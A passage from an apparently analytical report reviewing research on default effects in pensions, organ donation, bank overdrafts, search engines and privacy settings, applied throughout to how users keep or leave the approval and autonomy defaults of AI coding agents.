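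Three weeks later, students had another chance to withdraw. By exam day, the difference between the groups was gone, and students in both passed 4.40 exams on average. Behlen and colleagues think students kept the default at first because they didn't know how much they could manage, and withdrew once they knew.

In a second trial, the university signed students up for only one exam, in statistics. This raised sign-ups by 5 percentage points, and the difference was 6 points on exam day. Behlen and colleagues suggest that students can judge better than the university how many exams to take, but not necessarily which one to put first. The default didn't significantly raise the share of all students who took or passed the exam. It raised the pass rate by 11 to 12 points among business students who had answered an unrelated survey from the university, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison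 in advance.

An experiment with office thermostats suggests that a small change to a default can affect behaviour more than a large one. Brown and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature in OECD offices during the heating season. Small reductions in the default lowered the temperature staff chose more than large reductions did. Staff may have tolerated being slightly cold but turned the thermostat up when they were very cold.

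If autonomy settings work the same way, a vendor that moves its default from approving every action to accepting file edits might keep more users on the new default than a vendor that moves straight to bypass mode. The German trials are also a reason to measure the share of users who keep the default more than once. On the first day, a new user knows as little about the agent as those students knew about their exams. A few weeks later, the user has seen what the agent gets wrong and how many prompts it raises, and may have a good reason to change the setting.

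### Two seconds to decide

Defaults have a much stronger effect when people have almost no time. White and colleagues gave participants in a series of online experiments an extra $0.10 and asked whether they wanted to donate it. For some the default was to donate, and for others it was to keep the money. Some had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked, though in practice they took about six seconds on average in two of the experiments. With the results of all their experiments pooled, including several pilots, the shares who donated were:

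| Time to decide | Donating is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Default effect |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

The researchers preregistered the design and hypotheses of the largest experiment, which had 637 American participants. Among those with unlimited time, 66% donated when donation was the default and 64% when it wasn't. Among those with two seconds, making donation the default raised the donation rate by 46 percentage points if they knew about the time limit and 65 points if they didn't.

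Part of the effect is probably mechanical, because two seconds is barely enough to read a question and move a mouse, and anyone who didn't finish in time got the default. That would also explain why the effect was larger among people who didn't know they had to hurry. White and colleagues doubt this explanation, because participants with two seconds didn't report feeling less able to decide. Either way, the experiments are better evidence about people who run out of time than about people who have time to change a default and don't.

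Even without a time limit, a programmer who wants to get on with a task may give an autonomy setting no more than two seconds' attention, and is then likely to keep whatever the installer has preselected. In the pooled figures, a few more seconds reduced the default effect by more than three-quarters, so slowing people down at that moment could weaken it considerably.

### People who have never tried the alternative

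People may also keep a default because they wrongly believe that the alternative is worse. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated this reason from switching costs and inattention in a field experiment with American desktop users of the search engine Google. It had three main parts:

- Some users had to make an active choice among search engines. In this situation, keeping Google takes as much effort as leaving it, so anyone who had stayed only because of the switching cost should leave. As Allcott and colleagues reported in the 2025 version, this raised the share of the rival search engine Bing by only 1.1 percentage points.
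- Others received money to try Bing. They came to think better of its quality, and many preferred to go on using it.
- For another group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many of these users didn't switch back.

The first result suggests that switching costs matter little here, and the second that many users had underestimated an alternative they didn't use. On its own, the third could mean that people hadn't noticed the change, couldn't be bothered to reverse it, or had come to like Bing. Allcott and colleagues attribute it to inattention. The small effect of the active choice fits that explanation, because if effort were the main obstacle, more people should have left Google when leaving took no extra effort.

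The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption, made in the calculation for the invented company, that users who have to pick a setting choose what they want. Nearly all the Google users who had to choose stayed with Google, but many Google users who tried Bing ended up preferring it. An active choice shows what people expect from the options, and someone who has never let an agent work unsupervised can only guess what that is like. A company could get a better measure by having users try each setting for a week before choosing.

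A trial period with an AI agent might be less informative than one with a search engine, though. People can judge search results within seconds. Users who spend a week on "auto" will learn how pleasant it is to have no prompts, but if serious mishaps happen once in 500 days, the week will almost certainly pass without one. Users who try both settings may therefore learn the benefits of "auto" long before its risks.

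### One choice in an experiment, sixty prompts a day

Randomised experiments compare similar groups that face the same price, so they avoid both flaws in using Anthropic's August 2026 rollout to measure default effects. With enough participants, they can also show whether an effect differs between people.

Most of the experiments above measured the stay rate after a single decision, often within minutes, and their participants were neither experts in the subject nor users of an AI agent. The stakes were also often tiny, and the evidence is mixed on whether that matters. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no systematic difference between choices with and without real financial consequences, but Mertens and colleagues found the smallest nudge effects in financial decisions and suggested that people are harder to influence when a decision has a substantial impact on their lives.

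Repetition could make a far greater difference. Suppose that 1% of the remaining users leave "ask" each time a prompt offers a way to do so, and that 1% of users leave "auto" when they see its single notice. In an experiment that records only the first encounter, 99% of each group keep their default, so the default effect is 98 points. But with 60 prompts a day, 45% of the "ask" group have left by the end of the first day and 95% by the end of the fifth. Since 99% of the "auto" group still remain, the default effect has fallen to 4 points.

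In reality the 1% would fall over time, because the users who mind the prompts most would switch early and the rest would be less likely to switch. Some would want to approve each action. Others, after 300 prompts, may approve by reflex and no longer notice the option to switch.

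## What pension records show over the years

Pension records cover the same people for years, which few experiments do. Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. The payments get tax relief, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Employees used to have to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new staff with a preset contribution rate and fund. Employees can change either or opt out at any time.

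### Automatic enrolment at one company

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment in its pension plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or make a phone call, choose a contribution rate of up to 15% of pay, and divide the money among nine funds. After the change, new employees who did nothing contributed 3% of pay, all of it to a money market fund, which has low risk and low returns.

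Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% were in the plan, so 63% had kept the default of staying out. In the later group, 86% had kept the default of staying in. The default effect was therefore 49 percentage points, the difference in participation between the two groups. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining, but another comparison showed that this made almost no difference to participation.

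Most of the new employees kept the other presets too. After 3 to 15 months, 61% were still contributing 3% to the money market fund, a combination that only 1% of longer-serving employees had. When people chose for themselves, they most often picked 6%, the highest rate the employer would match.

The low preset of 3% led some people to contribute less than they otherwise would have. If automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one employee in eight was at 3% but would probably have joined anyway at a different rate. Among those in the plan, the average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Participation more than doubled, but average contributions across all employees, including those who paid nothing, rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

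Low earners kept the defaults most often. Among employees who earned less than $20,000 a year, 74% had kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, compared with 30% of those who earned between $70,000 and $79,000.

### Workers who join later

The effect of automatic enrolment on participation shrinks with time. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, reviewed their own research on several large employers. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points among people six months into the job, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years.

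Much of the decline in the default effect came from employees under opt-in who joined late. At one company without automatic enrolment, about 55% of new employees had joined by their second month and about 80% by their twentieth. With automatic enrolment, about 95% were already enrolled in the second month. The default effect can therefore shrink even if hardly anyone opts out, because employees under opt-in keep joining.

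Many of the latecomers had probably meant to join earlier. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Another employer required new staff to choose a contribution rate by a deadline. It later switched to an opt-in system, under which participation after three months was 28 percentage points lower and took two and a half years to reach the same level.

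A randomised experiment with employees in Afghanistan supports the same explanation. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) found that automatic enrolment in a savings account raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. They attributed most of the effect to present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans.

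People are also quicker to leave a default that costs them money. One of the companies that Beshears and colleagues studied raised its preset contribution from 3% of pay to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. After 15 to 24 months, the employees were at these rates:

| Default when hired | Contributing 3% | Contributing 6% |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 3% of pay | 28% | 24% |
| 6% of pay | 4% | 49% |

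The default effect was about the same for both rates, at 24 and 25 percentage points, but 28% of people stayed at one and 49% at the other. This differs from the Medicare drug plans, where people with the worst-fitting plan were hardly more likely to choose for themselves. The difference may be because an employer match is easier to understand than a list of covered drugs.

### How 2.2% of pay becomes 0.6%

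The effect on savings shrinks much more than the effect on participation. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) analysed natural experiments at nine American firms, each of which had introduced an automatic savings policy only for people hired after a certain date. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

Four of the firms introduced automatic enrolment on its own. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the employee opts out. The other three introduced both policies together.

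Choi and colleagues followed employees for up to five years and worked out how much each would have built up with a steady return of 5% a year. They converted this sum into the constant contribution rate that would have produced it. The average difference in this rate between the two groups of employees is a steady-state effect, calculated as if people who change jobs move to a firm with the same kind of plan and behave there as they did before.

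In the steady state, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of pay, automatic escalation by 0.2%, and the two together by 0.8%. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), estimated the effect of escalation at 0.3%.

Someone who looked only at the first year would have expected far more. For the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate falls as it takes more into account:

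| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, as a percentage of pay |
| :--- | :--- |
| Contributions in the first year only | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions that people lose by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Money that people withdraw when they leave | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because employees under opt-in raise their contributions faster than those who were enrolled automatically. The second occurs because many employees leave before they can keep the employer's match, which commonly requires staying for a set time, often three years or more. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of the employees had left within five years.

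Withdrawals account for more than half of the total decline. On average, people cashed out 42% of their balance when they left a job. Employers could also pay out balances below $1,000 without the employee's consent, and almost all of that money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many such small accounts, so people enrolled automatically lost a larger share of their savings than the others.

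These people had changed jobs, which gave them access to the money and a new decision about what to do with it. Few had changed the original setting. Some may have been right to take the money, since a person between jobs can need cash more than a pension.

People who stayed with their employer were not especially passive either. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third at least three times. The sample was only nine firms, and the effects differed a lot between them, but high rates of withdrawal and lost employer contributions also appear in much larger sets of American pension records.

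### A default that asks for more each year

Automatic escalation is a demanding default because it takes a larger share of people's pay every year. At the five firms that used it, only 40% of the employees still there on the first escalation date had their contribution go up. In a larger set of 21 plans, the figure was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but that figure was based mostly on who had opted out before the first increase was due. Many people may have agreed to a future increase and changed their minds when it arrived, as a present-biased person would.

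The 40% figure somewhat understates how many people keep the default, because employees who already contributed as much as the policy aimed for count as not accepting. At one firm, only 17% of all employees had an increase on the first date, but 43% of those below the ceiling did. Acceptance was also higher in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, at 63% after one year and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest the increases may have been more noticeable to the employees in their sample.

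Even if employees had accepted increases at Vanguard's rates, escalation would have raised saving by only about 0.9% of pay at the two firms that added it to automatic enrolment. Contributions at these firms rose only a little faster with escalation than without it, apparently because most of the people who accepted an increase would have raised their contributions anyway.

### A switching cost of about $250

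Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, estimates that switching away from the default feels as costly to employees as losing about $250. Earlier studies concluded that the figure must be $1,000 or more, because employees who don't join a plan with a generous match seem to be giving up money.

The estimate is lower because it allows for people who contribute more later to make up for contributions they missed. Suppose an employee earns $40,000 and the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar contributed, up to 6% of pay. Someone who contributes 3% for two years pays in $2,400 and gets $1,200 from the employer. Someone who contributes nothing in the first year and 6% in the second pays in the same amount and gets the same match. The late starter misses only a year of returns on part of the money, so a modest switching cost is enough to explain the delay.

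Many employees do catch up like this. In a 2019 draft of the same study, Choukhmane found that after three years the median worker under opt-in had contributed as much in total as the median worker enrolled automatically. In the published version, which uses records from more than 100 American plans and a panel of British workers, automatic enrolment produced large gains after 12 months but only modest ones after 36, though it made savings considerably more equal.

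The draft also reports on British workers who moved from an employer with automatic enrolment to one without it. In the new job, they were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the pension plan than colleagues who had never been enrolled automatically. Years of automatic enrolment had apparently not given them a habit of saving.

The $250 cost comes from a model of how people save over a lifetime, so it depends on the model's assumptions. It covers paying attention to a pension and working out a good contribution rate, as well as the paperwork.

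### German workers who opted out at once

Automatic enrolment has a much weaker effect when people have little to gain from it. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) studied Germans with "mini-jobs", which paid up to €450 a month. From January 2013, people who started a mini-job were enrolled in the public pension scheme by default, at a cost of about 4% of their pay. They could opt out with a one-page form. There was no rate or fund to choose, and the employer paid the same contribution whether or not they opted out.

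In the first month of a new job, 6% of workers were enrolled in a pension under opt-in and 29% under opt-out, a default effect of 23 percentage points. Under opt-in, 94% kept the default of not being enrolled. Under opt-out, only 29% kept the default, and about 70% opted out immediately. Those who stayed in got little for their money. For a worker earning €450 a month, a year of contributions cost about €210 and added €0.93 to the monthly pension.

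After 12 months in the job, the effect had fallen to about 16 points. It fell because workers who kept a mini-job for a year were more likely to enrol even under the old rules. Few people opted out late.

The size of the effect depended on what enrolment was worth:

- Workers within a year of qualifying for some type of pension had more to gain, and the effect was about 9 points larger for them.
- Very low earners had to top up their contributions to a legal minimum, and the effect was about 14 points smaller for them.
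- In a smaller sample linked to a survey, the effect was 20 points for people whose mini-job was their main job. It was 12 points for those who had it on the side and were already in the pension scheme through their main job.

People therefore kept the default more often when it suited them. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues also think the effect was small because the choice was simple and the form was short. That is plausible, but the choice was equally simple and the form equally short for all the workers, so the evidence comes from comparing the German case with more complicated American plans.

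Among the 821 workers whose answers researchers could check against official records, 24% had been wrong at least once about whether they were enrolled. The default effect was about 21 points for people who knew their status and about 41 points for those who did not. Inattention is the most likely reason, since the form takes so little effort to fill in.

The records also cover 10,376 people who started mini-jobs under both systems. Of these, 63% never enrolled, 2% always did, and 17% followed the default each time. The rest showed no consistent pattern.

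*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) classed about 85% of Danes as passive savers, meaning that they don't respond to tax incentives for saving and don't save less elsewhere when automatic contributions go up. This is different from the share of people who keep a default, because a German who promptly opts out of the pension scheme could still be passive in this sense.

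### A 12% default and a fund that kept its savers

A default contribution rate can also be so high that many people leave it. A British firm enrolled its employees at 12% of pay, several times the usual rate, and many of them left the default. As Beshears and co-authors explain in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12 Percent Default Contribution Rate*, the employer matched only contributions above 12%, so the default was probably a poor choice for almost anyone. The employees who kept it earned about a third less than would be expected from their contribution rate. As at the company Madrian and Shea studied, people with low incomes were the most likely to keep the default, though here they could least afford to contribute that much.

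Swedish savers, by contrast, stayed with a default fund for many years. Sweden's Premium Pension Plan, which began in 2000, invests a compulsory contribution from each worker's pay. Savers could choose from more than 450 funds, and those who didn't choose were put in a default fund. In *When Nudges Are Forever*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) examined the choices of all 7.3 million savers up to 2016 and concluded that the default's effects seem to last nearly two decades, "if not forever".

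In the first year, the government and the fund companies advertised heavily to get people to choose their own funds, and 67% did, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*. After the advertising faded, the share of new savers who chose fell to 18% in 2001 and 1% by 2016. Later savers may have differed from the first ones in other ways, but such a sudden drop suggests that the advertising mattered a great deal.

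In 2010, new rules let the default fund's manager borrow to invest, with leverage of up to 50%, which made the fund much riskier. Very few savers left, even though they could have switched to a fund almost identical to the old default.

People who had chosen their own fund were also slow to move. In early 2017, journalists reported self-serving deals at one fund company, Allra, and its auditor reported the company to the authorities. A month later, only 32% of those who had been invested at the start of the year had sold. Much of the persistence in Sweden therefore comes from people no longer thinking about their fund, even if they chose it themselves. The records show high stay rates but not how large the default effect was, because no group of savers had a different default fund.

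### Silent pension defaults and visible prompts

Pension results may not apply to AI agents, mainly because people may not notice a poor pension default until retirement, whereas they notice an approval prompt at once.

The Swedish fund resembles "auto" more than "ask". It took no more from people's pay than any other fund, it didn't interrupt them, and they stayed when it became riskier. If users of AI agents behave the same way, a vendor could widen what an agent may do in auto mode and few users would switch to a stricter setting.

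Defaults whose effects people notice are a better guide to how they will treat an "ask" setting. Most German workers opted out of a deduction from their pay, and most employees in the 21 American plans did not have their contribution raised on the first escalation date. These cases fit the prediction that people are less likely to keep a default that interrupts them, but they don't prove it. The German workers also had little to gain from enrolment, and the Swedes would have had to choose among hundreds of funds to leave their default.

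Late joining under opt-in may be the best model for how people leave the "ask" setting. In the American plans, people had little to remind them that they had meant to join, and the default effect took three years to shrink by a third to a half. A user who gets 60 prompts a day has far more reminders, so the same process could take only weeks.

Delay also does more harm to users of AI agents than to savers, who can catch up later. An employee who contributes nothing this year can contribute twice as much next year, but a programmer can't recover the minutes spent on prompts, and perhaps not a deleted database either. Suppose that switching away from the "ask" setting feels as bad as losing $250, and that the user's time is worth $50 an hour. That equals five hours of work, which someone who loses 5 minutes a day to prompts would recover in 60 working days. A patient user who expected to keep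 using the agent for a year would switch.

Starting over favours the default, though. In Vanguard's plans with automatic features, 52% of new employees have left the firm within three years, and each new job brings a new employer's default. Autonomy settings can reset much more often, because a mode changed by keystroke in Claude Code doesn't carry over to the next new session. If people had to start from the default every day, gradual switching would add up to little, even over three years.

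Most people can also keep a default that does little to achieve its purpose, as happened with saving at the company Madrian and Shea studied. The same would be true of the "ask" setting if most users kept it but approved prompts by reflex.

In Germany, the default had about twice as strong an effect on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. An AI user on "auto" might easily be unaware of the setting, particularly if it was set by an employer or an update.

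## Organ donation and bank overdrafts, where other people undo the default

When an American employer enrols its staff in a pension plan, payroll deducts the contributions and nobody else has to agree. Other defaults depend on people who may want something different. Hospital staff usually ask the relatives before acting on an organ donation default, and American banks earned fees from customers who switched away from the overdraft default.

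### Recorded consent is not donation

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors by default (opt-in), another read that they were (opt-out), and a third had to choose with no default. Changing the default took one mouse click. In the opt-in group, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

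The default effect was therefore 40 percentage points, and almost all of it came from the opt-in group. Most people agreed to donate when they had to answer, but many didn't when they had to opt in.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four with opt-in, the share of people recorded as consenting ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to more than 99% in Austria, France and several others. The lowest opt-out rate was nearly 60 percentage points above the highest opt-in rate. The Netherlands, with a population of 15.8 million, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but they had no effect on the rate.

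In an opt-out country, people count as consenting unless they have registered a refusal, even if they have never heard of the law. But they can become donors only if they die in circumstances that keep the organs usable, usually in intensive care. Staff then have to raise the subject, the relatives usually have to agree, and the organs have to suit somebody on the waiting list.

Few deaths lead to a conversation with the family about donation. An audit by NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the British donor register, covered 35,467 deaths in intensive care units and emergency departments in the year to March 2025. Staff discussed donation with 2,911 families, and 58.8% of those families consented. Britain had 1,403 deceased donors that year.

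Johnson and Goldstein found a much smaller difference in actual donors. After they adjusted for religion, education and transplant facilities, countries with opt-out had 16.4 deceased donors per million people between 1991 and 2001, compared with 14.1 under opt-in. The donor rate was therefore 16% higher under opt-out, although recorded consent was several times higher.

### Later studies of actual donors

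Early comparisons between countries mostly linked opt-out to higher donation. Abadie and Gay (2004), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, studied 22 countries over ten years and found a "positive and sizeable effect" on donation. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, also found higher donation under opt-out, but described the law as one factor among many. Countries with opt-out may simply have better-organised transplant services, and statistical controls can't fully rule that out.

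Studies that follow the same countries before and after a change of law avoid much of this problem, and they find a smaller effect. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) found that donation rates did not increase when countries switched to an opt-out default (*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?*, the result held when the model also included national income and deaths in transport accidents, which are a source of donors.

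*Does Implementing Opt-Out Solve The Organ Shortage Problem?* (Schulze Spuentrup, 2023) was more favourable to opt-out. It compared each country that switched with a weighted mix of countries that hadn't, and found gains in Argentina and Wales.

Opt-out may also reduce donation by the living, who can give a kidney or part of a liver. Güntürkün and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. After the switch, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, or 7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, a statistically significant drop. A deceased donor provides about three organs and a living donor usually one, so on these estimates the switch added 3.6 organs per million and removed 4.6. The estimated gain is too uncertain to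 establish whether the switch caused a net loss. An earlier version, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults*, used data only up to 2019 and put the rise in deceased donors at 2.79 per million, so the result also depends heavily on whether the data include the pandemic years.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all opt-out laws alike. In *Opt In?*, Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026) assembled data on 94 countries and separated strict laws, under which relatives have little power to object, from weak ones. Donation rose only after strict laws, while weak laws had a negligible or even negative effect. Strict opt-out is increasingly rare, so most of the countries that have switched recently adopted weak laws.

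### What silence tells a family

Chan and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which relatives try to work out what the dead person wanted. Registering under opt-in clearly shows that the person was willing, but someone who does nothing under opt-out may have been willing or may never have thought about it.

Suppose that 70% of people are willing to donate. Under opt-in, half of the willing register. Under opt-out, half of the unwilling register a refusal. Relatives follow any registered decision. If there is none, they agree only if they are sure enough that the person was willing. Under opt-in, 35 of every 65 silent people were willing, or 54%. Under opt-out, it is 70 of every 85, or 82%. These invented numbers give the following results:

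| How sure silent people's relatives must be | Donors under opt-in | Donors under opt-out |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 50% | 100% | 85% |
| 60% | 35% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% |

Opt-out does far better with moderately cautious relatives and far worse with very cautious ones, who refuse whenever they have nothing in writing. If the law took away relatives' veto, opt-out would yield 85% in every row. In a large laboratory experiment built on their model, Chan and colleagues found that opt-in generally led to at least as many donations as opt-out, unless registering was costly and relatives had almost no power to object.

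### England after May 2020

England switched to opt-out organ donation on 20 May 2020. The law now treats most adults who die without recording a decision as having consented ("deemed consent"). People can still register a yes or a no. Relatives can still refuse, which is why McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) call the law "soft" in *Evaluation of the Organ Donation Act*, an independent evaluation for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

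By March 2025, 4.0% of the population had registered a refusal and 39.6% had registered a yes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). By Johnson and Goldstein's measure, recorded consent in England was therefore 96%. The families gave a different picture. In the year to March 2025, their conversations with hospital staff ended as follows:

| What the person had done | Conversations | Ended in consent |
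| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Said yes, on the register or otherwise | 1,109 | 86.6% |
| Nothing, and deemed consent applied | 872 | 46.3% |
| Said no | 256 | 0% |
| Nothing, and deemed consent did not apply (children, for example) | 264 | 38.3% |
| All | 2,501 | 58.6% |

Deemed consent led to actual consent less than half the time. The 8-point difference between the second and fourth rows is not a default effect either, because the fourth row includes children and others who differ from the rest in many ways.

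More recently, the overall consent rate for the United Kingdom was lower still, at 57% from April 2025 to March 2026 (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026). Relatives refused in 602 (55%) of the 1,092 cases where deemed consent applied. Another 167 families overruled a relative who had registered or expressed a wish to donate.

The official test of the English law was earlier. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* examined 1,161 consecutive conversations from May to November 2022, after a two-year period for the change to take hold. The consent rate was 61%, below the anticipated 78%.

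Most of the 17-point shortfall arose because an earlier rise in consent did not continue, so the shortfall doesn't measure the effect of the law. Consent had risen from 63% in 2015/16 to 68% in 2019/20, and the planners assumed it would reach 73% without any new law. They then added the 5 points they hoped to gain from opt-out.

A second analysis covered 20,151 conversations from 2015 to 2023 and allowed for religion, ethnicity, the type of death and other influences. The odds of consent, meaning the ratio of yes to no, were 29% lower after the change, which would lower a consent rate of 68% to about 60%. But the analysis simply compared conversations before and after 20 May 2020, so it can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at about that time.

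### The pandemic as a rival explanation

The law took effect during England's first COVID-19 lockdown, and the authorities held back publicity about it. NHS Blood and Transplant accepts that it may never be able to separate the law's effect from the pandemic's. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) also reported in its board papers that the pool of potential donors was 18% smaller than before the pandemic. A smaller pool reduces the number of donors even if families consent as often as before, so the consent rate is a better measure of the default's effect than the number of transplants.

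The other UK nations help separate the law's effect from the pandemic's, because they changed their laws at different times. Wales had used opt-out since 2015, and Northern Ireland adopted it only in June 2023. Between 2020/21 and 2022/23, the consent rate fell by 7.9 points in England, by 8.3 in Wales, where the law hadn't changed, and by 14 in Northern Ireland, which still used opt-in. The Northern Irish figures come from about 100 conversations a year, so the size of that fall is uncertain. But something other than a new default was clearly reducing consent across the UK.

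So opt-out probably didn't cause most of the fall in England. But the law had no visible benefit either, and England ended up with nearly the same consent rate as its neighbours.

The pandemic would not necessarily have cancelled the effect of a new default, though. The Netherlands switched to opt-out in the same year. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, which compares the Netherlands with England, reports that the Dutch family consent rate peaked under opt-in at 48% in 2020, then was 60% in 2021 and 56% in 2025. Dutch consent started much lower than England's, so it had more room to rise.

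### Why little changed at the bedside

English families had much the same conversation after the law changed as before. They were in shock when someone asked them about donation, and they could say no. After the evaluation, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine argued that success would depend on more than legal reform, and recommended a simpler consent process. It also recommended better preparation for all staff involved, including those who aren't donation specialists, so that the subject comes as less of a shock.

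The NHS data fit this advice. Families consented in 69% of conversations when a specialist nurse and the medical team approached them together, and in 32% when no specialist nurse was present. After adjustment for other influences, the absence of a specialist nurse was associated with a much larger drop in the odds of consent than the change of law was. Part of the difference is probably because some families refuse before a nurse can arrive.

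Opt-out may also have made people less likely to record a wish. The number of people registering a yes for the first time fell from 1 million in 2019/20 to 727,000 in 2024/25. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) attributes this partly to the end of sign-up schemes with a pharmacy chain and family doctors, and suggests that the new law "may have caused apathy". If so, some willing people have not registered, which makes their families less likely to agree to donation. Families agree 87% of the time when the person had registered a yes and 46% of the time when the person had recorded no wish. Registering probably raises the chance of agreement by less than this difference, since people who register may come from families that favour donation anyway.

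Some people react to a new default by rejecting it. After the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed the opt-out bill in September 2016, the number of people registering a refusal surged, years before the law applied to anyone. Publicity can have the same effect on an existing default. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Donation and Transplant Group written update* (2025) reported just over 52,000 opt-outs in one quarter, 122% more than a year earlier, and gave negative stories in the press and on social media as the likely cause. The people who opt out after such news may be few compared with the majority who register no decision, but their families have a clear answer and no donation follows.

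### Banks and the overdraft default

If a customer with $3 in their account tries to buy a $5 sandwich, the bank can refuse the card or cover the payment. American banks commonly covered it and charged a fee, often around $35. From 2010, a Federal Reserve rule banned such fees on one-off debit card purchases and cash machine withdrawals unless the customer had opted in. If the customer hadn't, the bank would decline the card and charge nothing.

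The rule took its method from automatic pension enrolment, where employers have little reason to talk staff out of the default. Banks, however, lost fee income from every customer who stayed on the new default, and they controlled the forms, staff and screens through which customers could leave.

Many customers did leave the default. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls such defaults "slippery". In a summary of the article, Willis explains that banks made staying with the overdraft default more burdensome than leaving it. The rule didn't limit how often a bank could ask, so customers who refused could expect to be asked again until they agreed. As with repeated approval prompts, many customers could end up opting in even if nearly everyone refused any one request.

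Which customers leave the default also matters. Willis warns that they may be the ones who would benefit most from staying, and that firms can design the process to single them out. Suppose that 10% of a bank's customers pay 75% of its overdraft fees. If the bank persuades only these customers to opt in, the rule would look successful because 90% of customers kept the default, even though the bank would still collect three-quarters of the fees.

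Some customers may have opted in for good reasons. A driver who needs petrol late at night may prefer a $35 fee to a declined card, and the opt-in rate doesn't show how many customers were like that driver and how many misunderstood the offer or got tired of refusing it. Willis argues that a protective default is unlikely to work if firms have the motive and the means to move people out of it, unless regulators also restrict what the firms may do. She doesn't argue that everyone should stay on the default.

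### A vendor that can ask at the right moment

A default works only to the extent that relatives, sellers or administrators leave it alone. English relatives stopped donations for which the law had presumed consent, and American banks brought back overdraft fees that the law had turned off by default. Neither group had to change the default itself, because both could influence the decision later, when the default carried little weight.

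The vendor of an AI agent is more like the bank. It chooses the default and also designs the approval prompt, so it can offer "don't ask again" just when a user is tired of answering. It can also invite users who chose a stricter setting to switch, as Anthropic did once in August 2026. Users who get the most prompts will see the "don't ask again" option most often, and some of them get so many because their agents do a lot of risky work. Like the customers who overdraw most, they may be the easiest to persuade to change the setting and also have the most to lose.

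An AI vendor's interests conflict less with its users' than the banks' did with their customers'. A bank collects overdraft fees directly from its customers, whereas a vendor may lose a customer if its agent deletes that customer's database. A user who approves every prompt by reflex may also be safer with an automatic check. Even so, a regulator who required agents to ask by default would be repeating the overdraft rule if vendors could still use every prompt to invite users to turn that default off.

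## What privacy settings and software prompts show

A social network can show each post to a preset audience without asking the user, whereas a cookie banner interrupts visitors and stays on the page until they click something. Both involve defaults, and the firms that set them usually have an interest in the result. Researchers and software companies have measured how people respond to both kinds, sometimes with records of millions of decisions.

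### Facebook's preset audience

In 2011, Facebook showed everything a user uploaded to "Everyone", then about 750 million people, unless the user picked a narrower audience. For *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011) recruited 200 American users and read their settings through a Facebook application. Of the users' 116,553 photos, status updates, links and other items, 36% still had the default audience. The share was 26% for photos and 47% for status updates, perhaps because people think harder about who sees their pictures.

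Many Facebook photos were public although their owners didn't want them to be. Liu and colleagues asked users who should ideally be able to see some of their photos. Of the 907 photos in the sample, 414 had the default audience, which was everyone. The owners wanted that audience for only 118 of these and preferred a narrower one for the other 71%. The sample overrepresents photos from people who had changed few settings, so the figures don't apply to Facebook as a whole. Still, they give reason not to treat the share of people who keep a silent default as a measure of what people want.

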